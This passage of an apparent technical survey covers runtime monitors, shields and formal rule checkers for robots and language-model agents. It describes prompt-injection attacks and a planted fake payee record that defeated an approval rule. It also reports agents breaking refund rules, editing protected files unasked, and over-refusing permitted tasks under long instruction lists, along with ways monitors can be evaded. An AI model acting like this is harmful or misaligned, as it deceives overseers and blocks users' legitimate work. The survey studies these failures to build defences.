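Conformal guarantees become unreliable when new runs differ from the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour as common causes.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer assume a limit, ε, on the change in conditions. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If ε is 0.03 and the target is 95 per cent, the monitor uses the 98th percentile of past errors. The change can add at most 3 percentage points to the 2 per cent of errors that exceeded that value before, for a total of at most 5 per cent. This requires at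 least 49 calibration runs instead of 19. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite bound can guarantee 95 per cent.

That limit is easy to reach. In a simulated drone swarm, the researchers lowered the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 and estimated ε at 0.172 for a rule about one drone in a group of five. They therefore aimed for only 80 per cent coverage, which the robust method reached on average. For a rule about the whole group, the ordinary method fell short. They estimated ε using runs recorded under the new conditions, and a newly deployed system does not yet have such runs.

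Other methods use more information about the change. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns STL rules from data and gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) generates synthetic trajectories for the new environment and reports that its robust predictions kept 90 per cent coverage in all ten test environments.

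A monitor can also adjust its alarm threshold as it runs. A common method raises the threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet step, which keeps the long-run alarm rate near a target. Atarmla (2026) proves in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that this method can hide faults. Suppose the target is 5 per cent and the step size is 0.1. A fault that suddenly raises every danger score by 2 causes about 2/0.1 = 20 extra alarms, and then the alarm rate returns to 5 per cent. A fault that raises the scores by another 0.001 at each step lifts the alarm rate only to 6 per cent, however large the fault becomes.

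Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, reduce this problem by using the outcome of each run. Their monitor for vision-language-action models refits the last layer of its network after every run, but it adjusts its threshold only after successful runs, so failures cannot loosen the threshold. After N successes, the false-alarm rate is provably within about 21/N of its 10 per cent target, or roughly 2 percentage points when N is 1,000. The bound does not limit missed failures.

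In tests on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task or the model changed without warning, a fixed monitor rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The updated monitor did so 66 per cent of the time, which still leaves many failures hard to distinguish from successes. In simulation, the updated monitor's false-alarm rate stayed near the target except when two changes happened together.

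If engineers have verified a system with a certificate, they can monitor whether the certificate's condition still holds. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this with imaginary bets. In one example, a robot climbs a hill, and its certificate is valid if the robot slips on at most one step in four. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets on slips. With a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the money by 1.3 and any other step multiplies it by 0.9. If the robot slips on one step in four, the money stays the same on average, since 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.

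The money then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the robot runs. A monitor that sounds the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most the same chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the robot slips on half its steps, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 38 steps.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check whether inputs resemble the training data instead of predicting the outcome. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and it is useful because a neural network may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. One method described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training average relative to the usual variation. If the training images had an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation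 of 10, an image with a brightness of 140 would be four standard deviations away. Other methods learn how likely each kind of input is.

These monitors need no examples of failure, which are often scarce. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) set its monitor's threshold using only successful runs. Its robot was trained only with white and grey towels and usually failed with a different towel. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes RAPT, a monitor for humanoid robots. With false alarms in 0.5 per cent of episodes, RAPT improved detection of unfamiliar conditions by 37 per cent over the best alternative in simulation, but by only 12.5 per cent on physical robots.

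However, the monitor may warn about a harmless change, such as repainted walls, and miss a failure in familiar surroundings, such as a badly judged grasp. Like a latent safety filter, it also cannot detect a danger that its sensors do not measure. In simulated tests by Jadhav and colleagues, a score based on unfamiliarity predicted failure best on one set of kitchen tasks but did worse than the fixed monitor on another.

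### Early warnings and false alarms

A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures, but it causes more false alarms. Predicting further ahead has a similar drawback. In the F-16 test, the error bounds grew with the prediction horizon, so a monitor with a longer horizon has to warn at larger predicted margins.

The calibration data determines which kind of mistake the designer can limit. Calibrating on successful runs bounds false alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs with a 5 per cent error rate, so its threshold was the highest score in any of the 19. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that such calibration cannot guarantee that the monitor detects failures. To limit missed failures, the designer needs examples of failure or danger. *Calibrated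 Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses such examples and cites earlier work by Luo and colleagues that did the same for robots.

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 fail. A monitor that detects nine of them and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the other 990 produces about 50 false alarms and nine correct ones. For monitors of language-model agents, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4 to 57.9 per cent of alarms were false, and warns that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond.

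Warning time is a poor measure of a monitor on its own. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports average warning times of up to 38.66 seconds before simulated traffic collisions, depending on the alarm threshold. But a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run would also appear fast, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out. That paper uses a combined score that rewards early detection only if the detector also separates failures from successes.

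### Responding to an alarm

A warning has to come early enough for the response to work. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs two seconds to stop. With the 0.25-second warning that *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) specifies for an aircraft, that car would have only 2.5 m in which to stop. The best response also depends on how much disruption a false alarm would cause. Slowing down causes little, so a designer can let a weak warning trigger it and reserve a full stop or a switch to a fallback controller for stronger evidence.

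*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a protective stop on a robot arm. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints. Without this stop, 83 of 180 runs with deliberate faults left the safe region. No fault-free run triggered an alarm. But some strong pushes and large rotations took the arm out of the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. A monitor that must accumulate evidence therefore needs a faster safeguard, such as a safety filter, for sudden faults.

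Responding to alarms also makes a monitor harder to evaluate. If a robot stops and no accident follows, the alarm may look false even though the stop prevented the accident. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends using independent evidence of an approaching failure to judge whether an alarm was false. Engineers can also replay recorded runs in which nothing responded to the monitor, and compare its alarms with what happened.

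## Can language-model agents be held to formal rules?

A language-model agent can usually stop between one action and the next, whereas a moving robot may need several seconds and a clear path to stop safely. The model only produces text. To act on the world, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund 30 dollars on order 118", and ordinary software carries it out. A checker placed between the model and that software can compare each call with the rules and block any call that breaks them before it has any effect.

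The trace at this checkpoint lists the calls in order, with the tool, arguments and result of each. A checker can also track facts such as who the customer is or how many refunds the agent has made. Like a shield, the checker works with any model.

Models do not always follow the rules that developers put in their instructions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents with a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it.

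### A refund rule, call by call

Suppose a shop lets its customer-service agent issue refunds only after an approval, and never for more than 42 dollars. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use this rule to explain their checker, ContrAgent. In LTL, the rule is:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

ContrAgent first runs a few yes-or-no tests on each proposed call, such as "is this a refund?" and "is the amount at most 42?". An automaton with states for "awaiting approval", "approved" and "rule broken" takes the answers as its input, and the checker blocks any call that would lead to "rule broken".

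| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | awaiting approval | allow | awaiting approval |
| refund 30 dollars | awaiting approval | block | awaiting approval |
| request approval | awaiting approval | allow | approved |
| refund 50 dollars | approved | block | approved |
| refund 42 dollars | approved | allow | approved |

A blocked call does not enter the trace, so the agent can continue as if it had never proposed the call. ContrAgent also sends the agent a short message that names the rule and suggests what to do first, such as checking the refund policy.

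The formula has gaps that are easy to miss. A session with no refund request would violate it, because the "until" operator requires an approval at some point. Adding "or no refund ever happens" fixes this. One approval also covers any number of refunds on any orders, so the agent could pay out 42 dollars repeatedly. To prevent that, the rule needs a running total and must match the order number in the approval to the one in the refund. It must also check the approval tool's answer, or a refusal would count as an approval.

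Each rule in ContrAgent is an assume-guarantee contract, which consists of two formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid data from the service that authorizes refunds. The guarantee describes what the agent must do if the assumption holds. When something goes wrong, the operator can therefore see whether the agent or its surroundings caused it. The software can also find contracts that conflict, such as one that allows at most five calls to a tool and another that requires more than seven.

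A gate still cannot enforce a rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation because, as Ray proved, it cannot take back a payment. ContrAgent instead keeps the confirmation on a list of pending duties, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still does not send it. If the rule requires the confirmation to be the agent's very next action, ContrAgent can block everything else until the agent sends it, but the agent can still end the session without sending it.

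### What different checkers can express

Agent-C (Kamath et al.), *AgentSpec* (2025) and *VeriGuard* (2025) also give definite verdicts on an agent's actions. They differ from ContrAgent in how developers write the rules and when the check happens.

| System | What a rule consists of | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a large payment | when the triggering event occurs |
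| Agent-C | requirements on the order of calls, their arguments, earlier results and the tools' stored data | while the model is producing a call, before it runs |
| ContrAgent | LTL formulas with amounts and counts | before a call runs, when its result arrives and when the session ends |
| VeriGuard | program code written by a language model and formally verified | verification before use, checks during operation |

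Agent-C needs access to stored data to enforce rules such as "show order details only to the customer who placed the order". The trace may show that the agent has identified a customer, but not who placed the order. Agent-C therefore looks this up in the shop's database when the agent proposes the call. The guarantee assumes that no other program changes the data between the lookup and the call.

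To check a proposed call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including that call, into logical formulas. It gives these to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If it finds that none could, or fails to reach an answer, Agent-C discards the call.

If developers can run the model themselves, Agent-C then rewinds the model's output to the start of the tool call and regenerates it from there. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with the small open model Qwen3-8B, rewinding reduced the amount of text the model had to generate by 40 to 54 per cent.

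Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call that Agent-C lets through, where "compliant" means that some continuation could still satisfy every rule. If the agent tries to finish while a required follow-up is missing, Agent-C marks the session as an error, so only sessions that end normally are certain to have met all the rules.

Other designs work with probabilities. According to Xiao and colleagues, ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules with probabilities attached, while ProbGuard learns a model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Like the predictive monitors for robots, these designs can warn early but will miss some violations and raise some false alarms.

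Language models also plan for robots, choosing steps such as "pick up the cup". Xiao and colleagues describe Safety Chip, which uses LTL rules to remove unsafe steps from the planner's options, as a pre-shield does. AgentSpec also has versions for robots and autonomous driving. These checks restrict which steps the robot takes, but its movements still need a safety filter such as AEGIS.

Rules about places can be harder to express than rules about order. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) separately checks where things are, when events happen and what texts mean. Suppose a confidential file may not leave a building. If the file is on a laptop, the laptop is in a bag and the bag is in a car, then driving the car away breaks the rule. This chain can have any number of links and can change at any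 time. The researchers show that ordinary temporal formulas with variables cannot always capture this.

### Do agents still finish their work?

Tests of these checkers also count how many tasks the agent completes, to measure permissiveness. Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each group, in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid.

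Overall, Agent-C raised the share of these tasks in which the agent kept the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Those averages combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, where results could differ widely. Without Agent-C, Claude kept the rules in 93 per cent of ordinary retail tasks but only 24 per cent of adversarial ones. The table shows the ordinary tasks.

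| Model and tasks | Rules kept without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The perfect compliance score follows largely from the design, since only compliant calls get through. The rise in task success is more informative, but it is partly due to the scoring, because a task counts as a success only if the agent also kept the rules. An unprotected agent therefore gets no credit for a task it completed by breaking them.

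The gains were larger with open models. Qwen3-32B completed 26 per cent of the ordinary retail tasks on its own, 37 per cent with AgentSpec and 53 per cent with Agent-C. It completed only 10 per cent with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. But on the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 39 per cent with AgentSpec and 36 per cent with Agent-C. AgentSpec also allowed some rule violations, although its result depends partly on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote its rules. Agent-C's checks raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

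Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking, hotels and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks in which it was correctly stopped.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
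| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most of the work the agent was supposed to do. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions became less practical as the number of rules grew. With ten or more rules, agents instructed this way refused so often that they completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agents completed all of them.

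With a weaker model, safety under written instructions fell from 94 to 45 per cent, while safety under ContrAgent stayed at 98 per cent. The agent's success rate with ContrAgent still fell from 90 to 68 per cent, because a checker cannot improve the agent's ability to do its tasks.

The same contracts did less well in a second test, in which Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs by 23 models. The contracts caught 75 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs overall, but only 55 per cent of the 95 by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover. The false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent for most of the models.

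Two of ContrAgent's three authors work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source enforcement software was the starting point for ContrAgent. Their commercial interest in the result makes tests by other groups more important. The live tests of both ContrAgent and Agent-C used models from 2025. The rules in both systems should work just as well with newer models, but a more capable agent may find more ways to reach a forbidden result through calls that no rule covers.

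### Rule checks in commercial products

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers formal policy checks in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises developers to treat the language model as untrusted, because it can invent harmful actions and cannot reliably distinguish commands from data. The original rule language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier actions and their results.

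AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that lets an agent sell shares only if it received an approval within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. This rule closes two of the gaps in the simple refund rule, because it ties the approval to a particular transaction and checks whether the approval was granted. Developers can first run such a rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them.

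The history covers only one session, and the software that sends the requests chooses the session's identifier. If a rule allows three refunds per session, the count therefore restarts at zero whenever that software opens a new session, as AWS warns in its documentation. AWS also allows at most 25 history-based rules per policy engine, and none can use history more than 24 hours old.

A rule that limits a running total can also fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a transfer limit of 5,000 dollars that requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars before any has gone through. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because the total is still zero, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. Both rules would work if each transfer went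 through before the next was requested.

InfoQ reports that Cedar's tools for proving facts about a set of rules do not work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, so people who write rules about history cannot use those tools to check them. AWS's open-source version of Dogwood is for experiments, although AgentCore customers can use the language in production.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

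In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to transfer money. The benchmark AgentDojo simulates such attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work. Under ContrAgent's rule for these tasks, a value is suspect if it appeared in a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. If the agent tries to send money or data to a suspect target that the task does not require, ContrAgent blocks the tool call.

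Xiao and colleagues applied this rule to recorded runs by 22 models. It would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent of cases. For GPT-4o under AgentDojo's main attack, the share would have fallen from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, and the agent would have completed only one fewer ordinary task. A trained classifier reduced the share further, to 8.0 per cent, but ordinary task completion fell from 72.6 to 41.9 per cent.

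The result depends on the benchmark's own record of what each task should change. ContrAgent used this record to decide which targets were legitimate, and a real deployment would not have one. Another version of the contracts reduced successful attacks to 1.7 per cent, but the researchers had derived it from the same attacks they tested it on.

Of the attacks that the main version missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it include the attacker's text in its reply. In the other 18 per cent, the agent made a harmful call in which every value was legitimate, so the call did not violate the rule.

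*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general temporal rules, including one that required approval before any payment, to AgentDojo's recordings. On GPT-4o's runs, the rules detected 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also raised alarms in 29.3 per cent of 123 ordinary runs. The study was by a separate group and did not test Agent-C or ContrAgent.

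That false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking, but it is partly due to the recordings. AgentDojo users speak only once, at the start, so they cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore treated every payment as unapproved, and a list of risky tool names would have performed just as well. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5 per cent of the recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. A fair test of approval rules would need a benchmark with both such conversations and recorded attacks.

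A more specific rule allowed payments only to people or companies already in the user's account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of ordinary runs, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79 to 70 per cent.

An attacker can exploit this rule by writing to the trace. The researchers planted a line that looked like an account record and named the attacker as a known payee. In 94 per cent of the banking runs that the rule had flagged, this line removed the alarm. They fixed the problem by trusting a name only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and detection did not suffer. An example in AWS's documentation uses a similar rule, permitting transfers only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. An attacker who could trick the agent into looking up the attacker's own account might still succeed.

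Information-flow defences address the problem more generally by tracking where data came from. CaMeL separates the part of an agent that decides what to do from the part that processes untrusted text, so instructions in an email cannot change the plan. Progent uses rules to limit which tool calls the agent may make. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing information-flow methods rely on knowing in advance what each tool does, which is impossible when the tool can run any program.

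### Commands whose effects are not visible

Coding agents often work by running commands on a command line. A command that runs a script may contain only the script's name, but the script might delete files or send them to a stranger. Even a command whose action is plain to see can be harmless at one moment and harmful the next. Suppose an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory.

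Tether, built mainly at Google DeepMind, addresses this by running each command before deciding whether to accept it:

1. The command runs on a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes are not yet permanent. A proxy holds any outgoing network requests.
2. Tether records the program's requests to the operating system and infers from them what it did, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
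3. Every file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", which passes to any copy. Tether compares the actions and labels with the rules.
4. If every action complies, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Like an edit automaton, Tether can hold back effects until it has enough information to allow or block them. In the example, the copied inventory makes the report file sensitive, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. This also works if the agent passes the data through several intermediate files.

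The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to prove seven properties of their 24 rules. One is that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, lets secret data reach the agent. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. But the proofs cover only the actions Tether infers, so they do not apply if it misses one. To find such gaps, the researchers had another agent try to get around the system. That agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the problems it found.

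They then compared Tether with Auto Mode on 344 recorded attacks and 1,590 ordinary runs. Auto Mode is a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

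Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could vary between attempts. Most of Tether's false alarms came from agents editing protected files without being asked to, which an operator might want to know about. Others arose because Tether cannot determine how a program uses the data it reads. For example, when an agent searched every file on the computer for a word, Tether treated the agent as having learned the contents of the secret files.

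These results probably overstate how well Tether would do in practice. The comparison covered only runs whose actions Tether can model, which excludes programs that keep running in the background and most database work. Tether can block those activities completely, but many legitimate tasks need them. The researchers also refined the rules using runs from the same benchmarks, so the rules may not fit new tasks as well.

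### Harm that depends on meaning

Some attacks use the same calls and files as legitimate work. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a security flaw using the same call it would use to fix one. In a broader analysis of the two benchmarks, Sistla and colleagues found that 28 per cent of runs in one and 22 per cent in the other would require a monitor to understand the content.

On R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs, results depended heavily on who wrote the rules. Many of the unsafe runs involve privacy leaks, false information or bad advice. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues caught 24 per cent of the unsafe runs and flagged 16 per cent of the safe ones. ContrAgent caught 87 per cent, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. However, its developers had written the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, and a company that deploys an agent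 has no such list of everything that could go wrong.

Formal rules can also flag behaviour that harms nobody. Xiao and colleagues examined runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which Claude 3.7 had completed its task. In at least 97 per cent of these runs, the model had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Counting violations is therefore a poor way to measure danger unless the rules distinguish serious violations from trivial ones.

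Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model that classifies what an action means, such as whether an edit weakens a program's security, and letting the formal rules use its output. The rules could then cover harms that are not visible in a trace of calls, but any guarantee would hold only when the classification is correct.

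## Where do the guarantees stop?

A correct proof can still leave a system unsafe if one of its premises is false. The shield that removes five moves from the drone's options keeps it out of the building only if:

- the model covers everything the wind and the drone can do
- the sensors report the right cell
- the specification expresses what people meant
- the software runs as the proof assumes

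Researchers have documented failures of all four premises, and they have better remedies for some than for others.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that corrects its own model during operation. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must follow two rules:

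- G(high water → X pump on)
- G(methane → X pump off), because pumping in methane could cause an explosion

If high water and methane occur together, no action satisfies both rules. The original specification therefore assumes that they never do.

The specification is in GR(1), or "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a restricted form of LTL. Like ContrAgent's contracts, a GR(1) formula pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees that the system must keep if those assumptions hold. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include conditions on the starting state, rules for every step, and conditions that must recur forever. Because of the restriction, computing a shield takes only polynomial time, whereas for full LTL the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

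Writing the assumptions down also lets a program check them. The adaptive shield works as follows:

1. A checker compares each step with the assumptions. When methane and high water occur together, it pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples. Here it can simply delete the broken assumption.
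3. A second program tries to compute a shield for the new assumptions and the old guarantees. If no such shield exists, it produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the counter-strategy to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat this until a shield exists. The first pump rule becomes G((high water ∧ ¬methane) → X pump on).

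That last change required a judgment about risk as well as logic. Weakening the methane rule would also have resolved the conflict, but the researchers kept the rule because they considered running the pump in the presence of methane the greater danger.

The agents trained in a mine where the assumption held and were tested in one where it did not. The table shows averages over ten training runs for the learning agents. CPO is the constrained RL algorithm from earlier comparisons.

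| Method | Rules kept in training | Rules kept in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |

The fixed shield failed because it let the agent do anything when no action met both rules. The adaptive shield scored perfectly partly because the researchers measured compliance against the repaired rules, so an agent that left the pump off during a flood with methane present still complied.

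The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original model assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two once its oxygen level reached 48. An agent with a fixed shield always ran out of oxygen, while one with the adaptive shield never did. To achieve this, the repair deleted the goals of reaching divers in two parts of the sea.

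Repair starts only after an assumption has failed, so the system has to survive that first failure. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps. After oxygen use rises from 1 to 2 units per step, that ascent uses 46 units, and the submarine had 48 when the change began. If the change had come at 30 units, a submarine at the bottom could not have reached the surface. The original shield would have allowed it to be at that depth with 30 units, because surfacing at the old rate uses only 23. The researchers prove that a repair always yields rules that some shield can enforce, but in this case those rules could no longer include the oxygen rule.

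Some assumptions also cannot be checked this way. The guarantee that high water always clears eventually depends on methane continuing to clear for at least two steps at a time. This is a liveness assumption, so the checker can only warn that methane has persisted for a long time. The method also needs discrete states and may be slow for large specifications. A mine pump may be able to wait during a repair, but a drone in flight would need a safe fallback. One advantage over shields that learn transition probabilities for a fixed set of possible events is that the method can add events the designer had ruled out.

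### When the system misreads its surroundings

A shield chooses actions that are safe in the state reported to it. Suppose the drone is in (2,2), directly west of the building, but its camera software reports (2,3). The shield permits a move east, which is safe from the top row, and the drone hits the building. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classified an object correctly.

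To prove that perception is correct, engineers would need a mathematical model of how every possible scene produces an image, which is infeasible. They can instead measure how often perception fails and design the shield to account for those errors.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) presents a shield that accounts for perception error in an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway by camera. A conformal method like those used in predictive monitors turns each image into a set of possible positions and headings that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield permits an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. In simulation, this generally reduced failures compared with a shield that made no allowance for error in the camera-based estimate. But raising the probability enlarged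 the sets, which more often left the aircraft with no permitted action.

A conformal guarantee requires the images the aircraft receives to match the calibration images. They may no longer match when the shield is used, because it changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues left a proof for the complete system to future work.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reduced this problem by measuring errors separately for each true state. For example, it estimates how often the network reports "centre" when the aircraft is actually on the left. That rate does not depend on how often the aircraft is on the left. Because the data are limited, the method gives each rate a range, and the shield combines these ranges with the history of actions and observations.

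Suppose the shield puts the probability that the aircraft is in the centre between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise it must be on the left. The network then reports "centre". It does so with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft is in the centre, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is on the left. In the worst case, the new probability of being in the centre is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

In the best case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only from the centre, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 permits it, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it.

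This approach treats perception and control together and gives a guarantee for the whole run. If the true error rates lie within their ranges and each permitted action is safe with probability at least β, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least βᴴ. This simple bound applies when an action that is safe for the true state never leads to failure, as in the tests. With β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the bound is only 36 per cent. Guaranteeing 95 per cent over 20 steps would require β to be about 0.997, and a shield that strict might block almost every action.

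At the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5 per cent of 200 simulated taxiing runs failed and another 21.5 per cent got stuck. A simpler shield that used single estimates instead of ranges failed in 35.5 per cent. On a pole-balancing task, where observations almost identified the state, every shield that the researchers could run completed at least 97 per cent of runs safely at its best setting. Better perception may therefore help more than a better shield. The full method was too slow for the pole-balancing task, which had only 82 states. If fog pushed the camera's error rates outside the measured ranges, the guarantee would no longer apply.

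### When the formula means something else

Language models can now draft temporal-logic formulas from plain-language requirements, but their drafts are often wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. The model found 98.5 per cent of the basic facts the formulas needed, but only 44 per cent of its formulas were correct. One formula required a navigation system to choose an output immediately, when the engineers meant eventually.

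The researchers then had the model break each requirement into a tree of conditions and time words, which a conventional program turned into a formula. This raised accuracy to 88 per cent. The remaining errors came from ambiguous requirements. For example, one said a system should begin adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model translated this as "eventually", but the engineers meant "at the next step", which even a better translator could not have been sure of without asking them.

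Newer models do better without such help. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each. Depending on the model, 63 to 83 per cent of first attempts were correct. The kinds of error are more informative than the ranking of the models, which means little because there were so few requirements and all six models have since been superseded.

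One requirement permitted a manual override except under two named conditions, e and h. A typical wrong answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic control is on and p means that an override is permitted. The formula requires the system to permit an override when neither condition holds, but it does not forbid one when a condition does hold. A shield built from it would allow exactly the overrides that the requirement was meant to prevent. Across the six models, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

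In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors lead to misleading proofs. They gave language models 1,403 short C programs, 903 of them faulty, with a description of what each should do. The models wrote specifications, and a verifier checked the programs against them. A faithful specification should make the proof fail if the program is faulty.

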